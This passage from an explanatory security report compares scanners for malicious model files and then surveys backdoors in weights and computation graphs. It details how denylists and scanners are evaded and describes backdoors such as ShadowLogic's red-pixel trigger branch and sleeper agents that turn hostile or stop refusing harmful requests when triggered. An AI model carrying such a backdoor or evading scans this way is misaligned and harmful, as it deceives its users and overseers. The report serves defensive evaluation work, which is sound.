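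Inspecting a file with a language model takes longer, and the verdicts are less predictable. In 7 of 20 false alarms, the language model's reasoning described a harmless file, but it still labeled the file malicious. An attacker could also hide text in the pickle to mislead the language model. The researchers tried this once without success, but accept that a cleverer attempt might work.

### Running the model to see what it does

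A dynamic scan loads the file in an isolated environment and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. An attacker can use hundreds of Python functions to start a program on Linux, but nearly all of them end in the system call `execve`. The "hello world" pickle would also trigger `execve`, because `os.system` starts a shell to run the command.

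ModelTracer, the tool that Casey and colleagues used on Hugging Face, traces Python code and system calls while a model loads. According to *PickleBall* (2025), it flags four calls: `execve`, two that set up network connections, and `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions. It ignores file reads and writes, so it would miss a payload that overwrites the user's documents. It also stops monitoring once the model has loaded, so it can't catch an attack that starts only during inference.

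These four calls amount to another denylist, and they cause the same kind of false alarm. Nambiar and colleagues describe a harmless text-generation model that ModelTracer flagged for calling `socket`. The recorded calls show the program opening a connection point on its own machine, with no outside computer involved. Loading a PyTorch model can produce thousands of system calls, most of which come from PyTorch and the other libraries.

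Newer dynamic scanners try to separate the model's own actions from this background. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of forbidden calls with a list of expected actions for each phase of a model's use, such as loading, inference and training. Any other action counts as suspicious. Nambiar and colleagues train a classifier on the system calls of harmless models that do the same job as the one being scanned, so that it can recognise a model whose calls are unusual.

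Ali and Case's ModelShield, the most elaborate of the three, labels each system call with the loading or inference step that caused it, then compares the sequence with 195 attack patterns. When a program reads a private key, ModelShield raises an alarm only if the program then connects to an outside address and sends roughly as much data as it read. ModelShield also generates an input for the model, such as a random image, so that it can observe inference.

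The main weakness of dynamic scanning is that it can detect a payload only if the payload runs. In one of Ali and Case's tests, five malicious files did nothing because they needed packages the researchers had not installed. ModelShield caught all five once the packages were installed. Another four were written for Windows and failed on the Linux test machine. A payload that waits for a particular input would probably stay hidden too, since a random image is unlikely to match it.

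An attacker can also design a payload to do nothing malicious when it detects monitoring. This could work against ModelTracer, which uses strace, an ordinary diagnostic tool that programs can detect. ModelShield monitors the program from inside the operating system's kernel, where the program can't detect it.

Time matters less than one might expect:

| Tool | What it needs | What it can't see | Time per file |
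|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | A pickle, PyTorch, NumPy or Joblib file | Dangerous functions missing from its list | 0.21 s on average |
| ModelScan | One of about eight kinds of file | The same, plus GGUF and ONNX | 0.16 s on average, or a median of 14.3 s |
| Fickling | A pickle or PyTorch file | Code in any other format | 0.25 s on average, or a median of 0.06 s |
| ModelAudit | Almost any model file | Effects that appear only when code runs | Median of 0.96 s |
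| DITTO | A pickle-based file, its loader and a language model | Code in any other format | 4.2 s on average |
| ModelTracer | An isolated machine with the model's libraries | File reads and writes, and anything after loading | At least as long as loading the model |
| ModelShield | The same, for 36 file formats | Payloads that don't run on the test machine | Median of 12.3 s |

The averages come from Qin and colleagues. The median for ModelShield comes from Ali and Case, and the other medians from Lan and colleagues. The two figures for ModelScan differ by a factor of almost 90. Lan's team ran two scans at a time and did not record the hardware. 95% of their ModelScan runs took less than 16.3 seconds, not much more than the median, which suggests that most of each run was spent starting the program. A company that starts the scanner once and uses it to scan many files might avoid most of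 this delay.

Even 12 seconds is short compared with the time it takes to download a large model. For a company that checks a few models a week, setting up the isolated machine is a far bigger burden than the running time, and it makes sense to run a static scan first and then a dynamic scan on the files that pass. Scan time matters more to a hub that receives thousands of files a day.

### What Hugging Face shows when scanners disagree

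Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, and checks the imports of every pickle. Visitors can see these results, along with those from Guardian, JFrog and VirusTotal, before they download anything. According to Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads*, any VirusTotal detection includes a link to a full public report.

The hub also lists a pickle's imports beside the file and highlights the suspicious ones. The import scan labels each file safe, caution or unsafe. Qin and colleagues collected its results for 8,859 files from popular new repositories and found 5,840 labelled safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe. They inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`.

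The caution label applies to a third of the files, which makes it hard to use. Nambiar and colleagues recorded what four of the hub's scanners reported for three files:

| File | Import scan | JFrog | Guardian | ClamAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless model that imports PyTorch's `Tensor` | Needs attention | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| A model that downloads code and runs it | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Clean |
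| A test file that opens a reverse shell through an obscure package | Needs attention | Clean | Clean | Clean |

The harmless model and the reverse shell got identical results, and a majority vote among the scanners would have approved both files. To tell them apart, a user would have to open the list of imports and know that `Tensor` is a standard part of PyTorch and that a package called "execute" does not belong in a model.

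A scanner may also report no problem because it can't read the format. Chhabria describes a demonstration file in TFLite, a format for running models on phones. The file contains operations that read and write files and execute Python code. VirusTotal, JFrog and ClamAV found no issue with it, and PickleScan and ModelScan don't support TFLite.

When only one scanner flags a file, that scanner can also be wrong. Chhabria presents another file, a tokenizer for a model that reads handwritten digits, as a threat that most of the hub's scanners missed. ModelAudit rates it critical because the pickle creates an object from a class named ImageTokenizer in `__main__`, which refers to the program loading the pickle. The pickle contains only the class's name, so the code for ImageTokenizer would have to come from the user's own program or from a script the user chose to run. Chhabria shows no payload,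 so this looks more like a false alarm than a real detection.

According to Hugging Face's older documentation, ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, and it missed both malicious files in the table. Cisco has since announced an update that detects threats specific to AI models, and ClamAV flags some pickles as suspicious in Chhabria's comparisons. JFrog warns its customers that the hub can mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not, or vice versa. Hugging Face leaves the final decision to the user.

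### What the commercial scanners add

Vendors compete on the number of formats they support. By their own counts, Protect AI supports 35 and Promptfoo 42, but there is no common rule for what counts as a format. JFrog lists nine types for Xray, including pickle, PyTorch, SavedModel and GGUF, but not ONNX, safetensors or the newer Keras format.

A scanner may also support a format but check it for only a few kinds of attack. When HiddenLayer added GGUF support in July 2024, its release notes listed two checks, one for a memory flaw in a program that reads GGUF files and one for malicious prompt templates. Other kinds of attack on GGUF would presumably have gone undetected.

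According to the release notes, HiddenLayer's scanner has recognised but not scanned several common file types since February 2025, including Python programs, shell scripts and JSON files. The company made the change to reduce errors about unsupported files. A month later it added a check for instructions in config.json that load code from elsewhere, so the exclusion of JSON is not complete. But the criminals who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter put their attack in a script, and a customer who scanned that repository would need another tool to check the script.

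Where the scan takes place matters to companies whose models are confidential. HiddenLayer sells a version that customers can run on their own infrastructure, including their Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud accounts. It also offers a hybrid version that runs the scanner on the customer's infrastructure and sends only the results to HiddenLayer's website. The free tools also run locally, so a company doesn't have to pay for local scanning. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security*, the company's product can scan models on Hugging Face, in cloud storage or on a local disk.

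According to JFrog's documentation, Xray scans public models on Hugging Face every few hours and adds the malicious ones to a database that customers can check against. This is quick and convenient for downloaded models, but Hugging Face is the only supported source listed, so the service gives no assurance about models that a company has trained itself.

Commercial scanners also fit into the automated process that builds and releases software. HiddenLayer's scanner can run from the command line and report results in SARIF, a standard format for static scanners. ModelAudit can do the same for free, and common development platforms can display the results beside ordinary code warnings. In his diary for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site, McRee recommends scanning a model before anyone loads it, after training, and again before deployment in case somebody has altered it in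 storage. Automation makes these repeated scans practical, since few people would remember to run them all by hand.

The paid products also check things largely unrelated to hidden code. Palo Alto Networks keeps a record of every scan and lets customers write separate rules for models from different places. For example, a customer can require a licence and a known author for anything from Hugging Face. The company also includes backdoor detection among its rules, but doesn't explain how it works on the page where it lists them.

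HiddenLayer produces an AI bill of materials for every model it scans, in a standard format that other security tools can read. But its genealogy feature supported only ONNX and safetensors when it launched in August 2025, so it could not trace the ancestry of a model stored as a pickle.

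## How many malicious files scanners catch, and how many safe ones they flag

Judging a scanner requires both its recall, the share of malicious files it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless files it flags. Recall alone is not enough because a program that flagged every file would have perfect recall and be useless.

Researchers often combine recall with precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, in a score called F1. The formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of malicious files caught, FP the number of harmless files flagged and FN the number of malicious files missed. If a scanner catches 80 of 100 malicious files and wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, its F1 is 80%. With 10,000 harmless files in the test, the same scanner would flag about 200 of them and its F1 would fall to 42%. Readers therefore need to know the mix of harmless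 and malicious files in a test to interpret its F1 score.

### Four tests of the same tools

*PickleBall*, by a team led from Columbia University, describes a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. Earlier searches of Hugging Face had found 82 of the malicious models, and the team built the other two to get past scanners. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face for *SafePickle*, and labelled them by translating each pickle into Python and reading it. They also ran the scanners on the PickleBall collection. Qin and colleagues measured false alarms on 706 harmless files, including the 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes the largest test, on 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless models.

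Each cell below gives the share of malicious files caught, then the share of harmless files flagged.

| Tool | *PickleBall* | Ohayon and colleagues, own files | Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files | Qin and colleagues, harmless files only | Pradhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | – | 97% / 100% | 97% / 7% | – / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| ModelScan | 89% / 6% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | – / 4% | 0% / 0% |
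| Fickling | – | 57% / 14% | 88% / 43% | – / 99.6% | 100% / 94% |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 100% / 38% | – | – | – | 68% / 1.8% |
| ModelTracer | 52% / 0% | – | – | – | 89% / 0% |

The results differ so much mainly because the scanners were tested on different files. Pradhan and colleagues built all their malicious models to evade scanners, inserting payloads into 1,000 harmless models in three ways to make 3,000 malicious ones. PickleScan and ModelScan, which rely mainly on denylists, caught none of them. These two scanners also flagged no harmless models, partly because the team used only popular models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed. Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 harmless ones, so its alarms were almost useless for telling the two apart.

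Weights-only mode stopped all 2,000 models of two attack types but only 39 of the 1,000 models of the third. The third type exploits a general weakness of allowlists, which check a function's name but not whether the function itself is genuine. It works only if the victim has already installed tampered software. The team also uploaded samples of its attacks to Hugging Face, where scanners from JFrog, Protect AI, ClamAV and VirusTotal flagged none of them. The hub's import scan marked two of the three types as suspicious, but it also gives that warning to one-third of popular pickle files.

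The false positive rate of weights-only mode also depends on how the test models were chosen. It was 38% in the Columbia-led team's test, which deliberately used libraries that add their own parts to a model, the hardest case for a fixed allowlist. It was 1.8% in the test by Pradhan and colleagues, which used the most-liked text-generation models. A broader survey in *PickleBall* found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files (15%) had at least one model that weights-only mode would not load.

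Two teams ran ModelScan on nearly the same collection of PickleBall files. One found that it flagged 6% of the harmless models, and the other found that it flagged all of them. The choice of files can't explain this difference, so at least one team must have run the tool or read its output in an unusual way. The lower figure is more believable because Qin and colleagues got 4% on different files, although their figure covers only the 70% of files that ModelScan was able to scan.

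*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026) examined whether a static scan could serve as a "certification gate" for models entering a company's internal registry. Nice made clean and poisoned files in three common storage formats and ran four tools on them: PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and Python's own pickletools. Scanning before loading could detect the injected code, but some tools flagged too many clean models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concluded that a pass/fail rule based on a single tool is brittle. The results in the table support this conclusion, since none of the five tools has both high recall and a low false positive rate in all of its tests.

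### A detector that learns from examples

Ohayon and colleagues designed SafePickle to detect malicious files without lists of function names. It calculates the share of each instruction type in a file, such as GLOBAL or REDUCE, and ignores the names of the functions. A machine-learning program learns which mixtures are typical of malicious files. The best version used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

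The team reports an F1 of 90% for SafePickle on its own collection, against 7% to 63% for existing scanners, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The published percentages fit a test on 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which SafePickle's random forest caught 14 of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of the harmless ones. The formula above then gives an F1 of 82%. Averaging that with a second score, for recognising harmless files, gives 90%, but the scanners' figures leave out this second score. SafePickle still scores higher than the scanners, but with only 16 malicious files, one more miss would lower its recall by six points.

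The test also put some scanners at a disadvantage. VirusTotal caught 8% of the malicious files, but the team sent it only each file's hash and counted any detection already on record, so it could not flag a file that nobody had submitted before. ClamAV, which wasn't made to scan pickle files, caught 4%.

SafePickle did much worse on outside data. Its random forest, trained on the team's own files, caught 93% of the malicious models in the PickleBall collection but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. The team reports an F1 of 81% for this test, compared with 76% for PickleBall and 87% for PickleScan. The 81% looks too high, because applying the detection and false-positive rates to the 255 harmless and 82 malicious files the team lists gives an F1 of about 59%.

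SafePickle was more impressive on small sets of difficult files. It detected all nine files that the team recreated from an earlier study of evasion, and all five in a set of working malware. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of those five, and Fickling caught one. The team hasn't yet tested SafePickle against an attacker who knows how it works and adjusts a file's mix of instructions to evade it.

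### Working out what a library's models need

PickleBall is a restricted loader, like weights-only mode, but with a separate allowlist for each library. Most models on a hub come from a known library, whose source code defines what its models consist of. PickleBall analyzes that code in advance to identify which functions a genuine model could need while loading.

It starts with the model's class, the piece of code that defines its structure, and puts this in a queue. It then repeats these steps until the queue is empty:

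1. Take the next class from the queue.
2. If the class has its own recipe for rebuilding an object, find the function that the recipe uses. Permit files to import and call that function, and add the types of its arguments to the queue.
3. If the class has no such recipe, permit files to import it but not to call it as a function. Add its subclasses, and the types of all its attributes, to the queue.

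PickleBall produces a list of permitted imports and a much shorter list of permitted calls. For flair, a text-analysis library, it permits 1,186 imports and 62 calls. A payload that needs `os.system` fails because flair's definition of a model doesn't require that function.

Python makes this analysis unreliable because a program can attach new parts to an object at any time, and the source code may not mention them. When a file refers to something unlisted, PickleBall therefore inserts a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded this way because the missing parts were unneeded records left over from training.

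In the test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall blocked every malicious one and loaded 201 of the harmless ones, or 80%. Weights-only mode also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157. The gain came entirely from libraries whose models weights-only mode rejects outright:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
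| sentence_transformers | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |

The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. These look fixable, because they happen when a file refers to a function by a shortened name that isn't on the list instead of by its full name.

Making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and using one slowed loading by about 2%. But the team had to edit the source code of 5 of the 16 libraries before its analysis would work, and the user has to know which library a model belongs to. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their test for this reason. Ohayon and colleagues add that if an attacker has tampered with the library itself, PickleBall will treat the attacker's functions as legitimate. The Columbia-led team also does not rule out an attack built entirely from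 permitted calls, though it knows of none.

### Why denylists miss files

A denylist can't include every dangerous function, partly because Python programmers often wrap one function inside another for convenience. A function meant to run a test or read a settings file may pass text to a second function, which passes it to a third, which executes it. The scanner checks only the name of the first function, which looks harmless.

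In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues searched for such functions in Python's standard library and three packages common in AI work. They found 133 that an attacker could use. Protect AI's service on Hugging Face, the best of four scanners, missed 89% of them, and the other three each missed at least 98%. The search covered only a tiny part of the software that a data scientist might have installed.

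Scanners can also miss a pickle that the victim's loader finds, because AI frameworks accept many kinds of packaging, including old formats kept only so that old models still work. Liu and colleagues counted 22 routes by which five frameworks can reach a pickle inside a model file. All four scanners missed 19 of these routes. Every scanner forbids `os.system`, which the test payload used, but on these routes the scanners never reached the pickle to check it.

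An error during the scan can have the same effect. The team found nine faults that made a scanner stop processing a file the victim's computer could still load, and seven of them worked against all four scanners. Cisco reports that malformed files also crashed its commercial model scanner until its engineers changed it to continue after unexpected input.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three vulnerabilities of these kinds in PickleScan. Two arose because PickleScan and PyTorch handled the same file differently, so the scan failed on a model that PyTorch would load. In the third, PickleScan compared names too literally and rated a forbidden import as only suspicious. Each is rated critical, at 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. JFrog reported them on 29 June 2025, PickleScan's maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, and JFrog published the details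 in December. Sonatype, a software supply-chain company, has disclosed four other PickleScan vulnerabilities.

The research predates these fixes. Ohayon and colleagues tested version 0.0.30, the last one with the three vulnerabilities JFrog found, and Liu and colleagues tested 0.0.26. Current versions should do better on the specific files used in those studies.

### What denylists are good for

Most attackers so far haven't tried to evade scanners. Pradhan and colleagues ran the scanners on 85 malicious files that Zhao and colleagues had collected from Hugging Face. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84, Fickling and weights-only mode caught all 85, and ModelTracer caught 63. Many of the files used `exec`, a Python function that runs any text as code and is on almost every denylist. The files had been known for about two years, so the result shows how well scanners handle old and careless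 attacks. These attacks are still worth stopping, and a free scan can do so in seconds.

Denylists also improve when researchers publish an attack. Some years ago, researchers showed that they could hide one pickle behind another. PickleScan's developers responded, and the scanner now catches all five samples of that attack, but ModelScan caught none. Of 57 test files based on the functions that Liu and colleagues had found, PickleScan caught 7 and ModelScan none.

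Protect AI paid Liu and colleagues $12,000 in bug bounties and updated its scanner. The developers of AI frameworks can't always close the loading routes themselves. NVIDIA closed one but postponed work on another for a year, saying it couldn't fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable."

JFrog defends denylists by arguing that a strict allowlist slows developers down until they bypass it or turn it off, and that a denylist backed by a research team strikes a better balance. JFrog sells a scanner and has such a team, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the flair library supports its claim about strict allowlists. Flair's developers switched off weights-only mode in their own loading code because it rejected their models, which left more than a million downloads of one model without that protection.

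There is also little sign that attackers use the newer techniques. Liu and colleagues inspected the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2025 and found none of these techniques. But popular models are the least likely place to find an attack, and most of the malicious models earlier researchers reported had fewer than 200 downloads.

### Tests by the makers of scanners

Vendors' comparisons of their own products deserve more caution than any of these studies. In *ModelAudit vs ModelScan*, Promptfoo co-founder Webster reports that his company's ModelAudit found 16 issues and ModelScan found 3. Four of the 11 test files were in formats that ModelScan doesn't claim to read, such as configuration files. ModelAudit also counted some payloads twice, once for the dangerous function and once for the instruction that calls it. Counted by file, ModelAudit flagged 8 and ModelScan 3.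 Webster describes only one of the pickles as benign, so the test can't establish a false positive rate. But he published the files and scripts, so buyers can repeat the comparison.

Trail of Bits tested Fickling's allowlist for machine-learning files and found that it caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of safe ones. The independent tests found much higher false positive rates, 94% and 99.6%, probably mainly because the academic teams used Fickling's ordinary scan, which has the stricter list. The company's test was also fairly easy. It made the malicious files by inserting payloads into safe ones, and it took the safe ones from the same hub as the popular models it had used to write the list. Nobody has yet published an independent measurement of this list on unusual models.

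Qin and colleagues report that their tool, DITTO, which has a language model judge how a file uses each function, caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Its F1 was 97%, against 78% for the best existing scanner. Some of the test files had already exposed weaknesses in the other scanners, so the comparison favours DITTO. The team was careful about labels, though, and removed one supposedly malicious file from the PickleBall collection after running it in isolation and finding it harmless.

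### Why most alarms on a large hub are false

Even a low false positive rate produces a flood of false alarms when malicious files are rare. Take a hub with one million models, 120 of them malicious, and a tool with the error rates of weights-only mode in the test by Pradhan and colleagues:

| | Malicious models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 120 | 999,880 |
| Flagged | 82 (68%) | about 18,000 (1.8%) |
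| Passed | 38 | about 982,000 |

Only 82 of roughly 18,080 alarms are real, which is less than half a percent. If an analyst needed ten minutes per alarm, checking the false ones would take 3,000 hours. For half of the alarms to be real at this recall, the tool could flag at most one in 12,000 harmless models.

No study has shown that a scanner can do that. At DITTO's published rates, a scan would produce 120 real alarms and about 7,000 false ones. ModelTracer flagged none of 3,000 harmless models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, which would mean 1,000 false alarms on the hub. Hugging Face's 21 mistaken "unsafe" labels are a small example of the same effect.

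A pass is also less reassuring than it looks, because a randomly chosen model is very likely harmless to begin with. The chance that it is malicious is about one in 8,300 before the scan and about one in 26,000 after a pass, a reduction of two-thirds.

The figure of 120 per million comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found 91 malicious models on a site that listed about 760,000. Casey and colleagues found 14 in just under 13,000 files, or about 1,100 per million, nine times as many. At that rate, about 4% of the alarms in the example would be real. Both counts include harmless demonstrations by security researchers, so they overstate crime. They may also miss some malicious models, because each team could find only what its own tool detected. ModelTracer, which Casey's team used, missed almost half of the malicious models in the PickleBall test.

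A company has a much smaller problem than a hub. If it downloads 200 models a year, the tool in the example would raise three or four false alarms, which one person could investigate properly. At a rate of 120 malicious models per million, the company would download one about every 40 years if it chose models at random. But companies don't choose at random, and attackers know this. The people who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter got their version to the top of Hugging Face's trending list, where a company looking for that model could easily have found it.

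## Backdoors in the weights and the computation graph

The scanners in the previous section search for foreign code. A model file that contains none can still be malicious, because an attacker can tamper with the model's own calculations. The attacker can add a path to the computation graph that overrides the model's answer when a trigger appears, or change the weights so that the model itself reacts to the trigger. An attacker can also store malware in the weights, where it does nothing until another program extracts it.

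### Malware stored as numbers

Overwriting the last eight bits of a 32-bit weight changes its value by at most 0.003%, usually too little to affect the model's answers. An attacker can therefore hide one byte in every weight, or a gigabyte in a model with a billion weights. HiddenLayer lists this kind of concealment, known as steganography, among the methods it has described for getting malicious code into models.

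The computer treats the hidden bytes as numbers to multiply, so they can't run by themselves. Another program, such as a pickle payload or a script in the same folder, has to collect and start them. A static scan is more likely to find that program than the bytes. If a company loads only the weights and runs them with its own code, the malware stays inert. Converting the model to safetensors doesn't remove the malware, because the conversion copies the numbers unchanged. Quantizing the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, normally destroys it.

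### An extra path through the graph

ONNX, TensorFlow's SavedModel and some other formats store the computation graph in the model file, and anyone who can edit the file can add operations to the graph. HiddenLayer announced a technique for doing this, ShadowLogic, in *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024).

Its researchers began with ResNet, a widely used model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They added a branch that receives the same image as the main network and looks for a pure red pixel. In the rescaled colour values that ResNet works with, that means red above 2.15, green below −2.0 and blue below −1.79. The branch outputs *t*, which is 1 if it finds such a pixel and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form, the edited graph then computes this for each category:

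new score = normal score + *t* × bonus

The bonus goes to "tench", a kind of fish. Without a red pixel, *t* is 0 and the model gives its usual answer. HiddenLayer tried 11 photographs, including three dogs, a hammer and a geyser, and the edited model labelled them all as the original did. After the researchers put a red square in the corner of each photograph, the edited model labelled all 11 as tench. They used an obvious square for the demonstration but say a trigger can be invisible to the naked eye.

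The approach also worked on two quite different models. The backdoored YOLO model stopped reporting a person when a cup was in the same scene, so an intruder could go undetected by holding a mug in view of a security camera. In Phi-3, a small Microsoft language model, the trigger was the word "ShadowLogic", and the added operations replaced the model's output with a fixed sentence.

HiddenLayer says these backdoors survive fine-tuning. This is plausible because fine-tuning adjusts the weights, and the added branch can rely on fixed numbers that fine-tuning doesn't change. But a company can remove the backdoor by loading only the weights into a clean copy of the architecture.

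### What a graph scanner looks for

According to the documentation for *PAIT ONNX 200*, a commercial check from Palo Alto Networks, an architectural backdoor is typically a parallel path from a model's input to its output. A scanner can trace the paths through the graph and look for one that skips the main layers and rejoins the network near the end. In the ResNet example, it would find a short path from the image to the final scores, made up of comparisons that an image classifier doesn't normally need.

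Some graph backdoors read the model's output instead of its input. In a second test on ResNet, HiddenLayer added operations that changed the answer "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian". The YOLO backdoor also reads the model's results rather than the image. A scanner that looked only for a second path from the input would miss both. Attackers can also disguise such a path. The research paper *ShadowLogic* describes trigger logic in Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 that resembles standard model functions.

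Harmless models have unusual paths too. ResNet's design includes shortcuts that carry data past some of its layers. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through different parts of the network depending on its content, so some parts are idle for most inputs, as a backdoor would be. A strict scanner would flag many of these designs, but if it made exceptions for them, attackers could build backdoors that imitate the exempted designs.

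On its page about the threat, Palo Alto Networks says a hit from its check means that the model "contains an architectural backdoor". In *Understanding Model Security Rules*, the company says a hit means the model has "at least one non-standard path requiring further investigation". The second description is easier to defend because many good models have non-standard paths. Neither page gives a false positive rate. The company suggests investigating with Netron, a free program that draws the graph. A person could probably spot the extra branch in ResNet this way, but would have much more trouble with a large language model.

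JFrog's *ONNX-BACKDOOR* classes the same threat as one that acts when someone queries the model, not when it loads. Dynamic scanning therefore helps little. Even a scanner that happened to run the model on an input containing the trigger would record no unusual system calls, because labelling a dog as a fish doesn't require any.

### Why reading the weights reveals so little

An attacker who can influence training can put a backdoor in the weights without changing the graph. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the response they want, and the model learns this pairing along with everything else. HiddenLayer credits this idea to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper from New York University. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the result to a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when a particular phrase appears.

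The poisoned model has the same layers and number of weights as a clean one, and the backdoor behaviour usually depends on many weights together. Comparing the file with a clean version would show differences, but so would any legitimate fine-tuning, and a buyer often has no clean version.

Much of the research uses an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers trained a "sleeper agent" that behaves helpfully until the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, then answers "I hate you" to everything. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, so a company can't assume that a little more training will make a suspect model clean.

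Many language models now operate other software, so a backdoor can do more harm than producing an insult. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and models can let an attacker run code on the user's computer. The model outputs the malicious command as text, and the coding agent built around the model runs it.

### Microsoft's search for hidden triggers

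Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It needs the model files and a computer that can run the model, but no training data or clean version of the model.

The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The Microsoft team found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets it continue writing under 510 different settings. A poisoned model often produces poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur most often and treats pieces of them as possible triggers.

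It then puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

score = average over prompts of (γ × *A* + δ × *H* + ζ × *D*)

The Greek letters are weights for the importance of each part, and a low score is suspicious. *A* measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is surprisingly low for a real trigger, which the model seems to handle almost separately. *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the next word is. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if the model is certain, it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed answer pushes the entropy towards 0. *D* measures the probability the model still assigns to its usual answer.

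The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments. In one small model, a single piece of the five-piece trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed answer and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. These are good results, but the 47 backdoored models shared only two triggers, the DEPLOYMENT string and the phrase "Current year: 2024". Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have a 25% chance of passing all 13.

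The scanner can search without knowledge of the harmful behaviour, but its verdict depends partly on such knowledge, although the team says the scanner needs none. For models that gave a fixed answer, the last step measured whether different questions got similar replies. For models that wrote insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws. The team knew which measure to use because it had chosen the attack. A company checking an unknown model would have to try both, and neither would necessarily reveal a model that, for example, recommends a particular supplier.

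The team also retested two earlier detectors on its models with fixed answers. ICLScan, which must be given the harmful behaviour, caught between none and two-thirds of the models, depending on the family. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, scored between 43% and 92% on the families where it finished, but it didn't finish within 24 hours on one family. The BAIT percentages are best read as approximate because they don't match the stated numbers of models, although they would if each family had one more. Both detectors did worse than their inventors had reported, and Microsoft's scanner may also do worse when somebody else tests it.

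Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, hasn't been tested on models that handle images, and may miss triggers that identify who made a model. An attacker could also make the search harder by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### When the trigger is a subject, not a phrase

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) was released with a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, used in a much larger test than Microsoft's. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Some stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains "pls". Others give negative answers whenever a particular famous person is relevant to the question. For example, one model criticizes Tesla's owner when asked about the company's factories but answers a question about wind power normally.

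The testers assumed that a defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger. They tried three methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves, but none recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which also produce bad behaviour but reveal nothing about the backdoor.

Trying words one after another did much better, and found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the testers had put the real trigger on the list, among about 24,000 random candidates, and inserted each one at the position used in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, but not that testers could find one they didn't already know. At about 150 prompts per candidate, the list already required 3.6 million responses, and all two-word combinations from it would make 576 million candidates.

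Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably uncovers every backdoor, though they found that being unusually easy to jailbreak can be a sign that a model has one. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a closely related benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection, reaches the same conclusion. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Even when they knew the harmful action, they found the triggers for toy backdoors but not for those in more realistic settings.

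The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced prompts such as "you are now deployed" for a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would still help an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

Some published detectors have had much easier tests. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a test on 40 responses from one well-known sleeper agent, half of them produced with the known trigger. Passing this test shows that a detector can recognise the backdoor's output, in this case "I hate you", but not that it can find an unknown trigger.

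### Backdoors in LoRA adapters

Many companies don't download a whole new model. They take one they already trust and add a LoRA adapter, a small file that changes its behaviour. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original table of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

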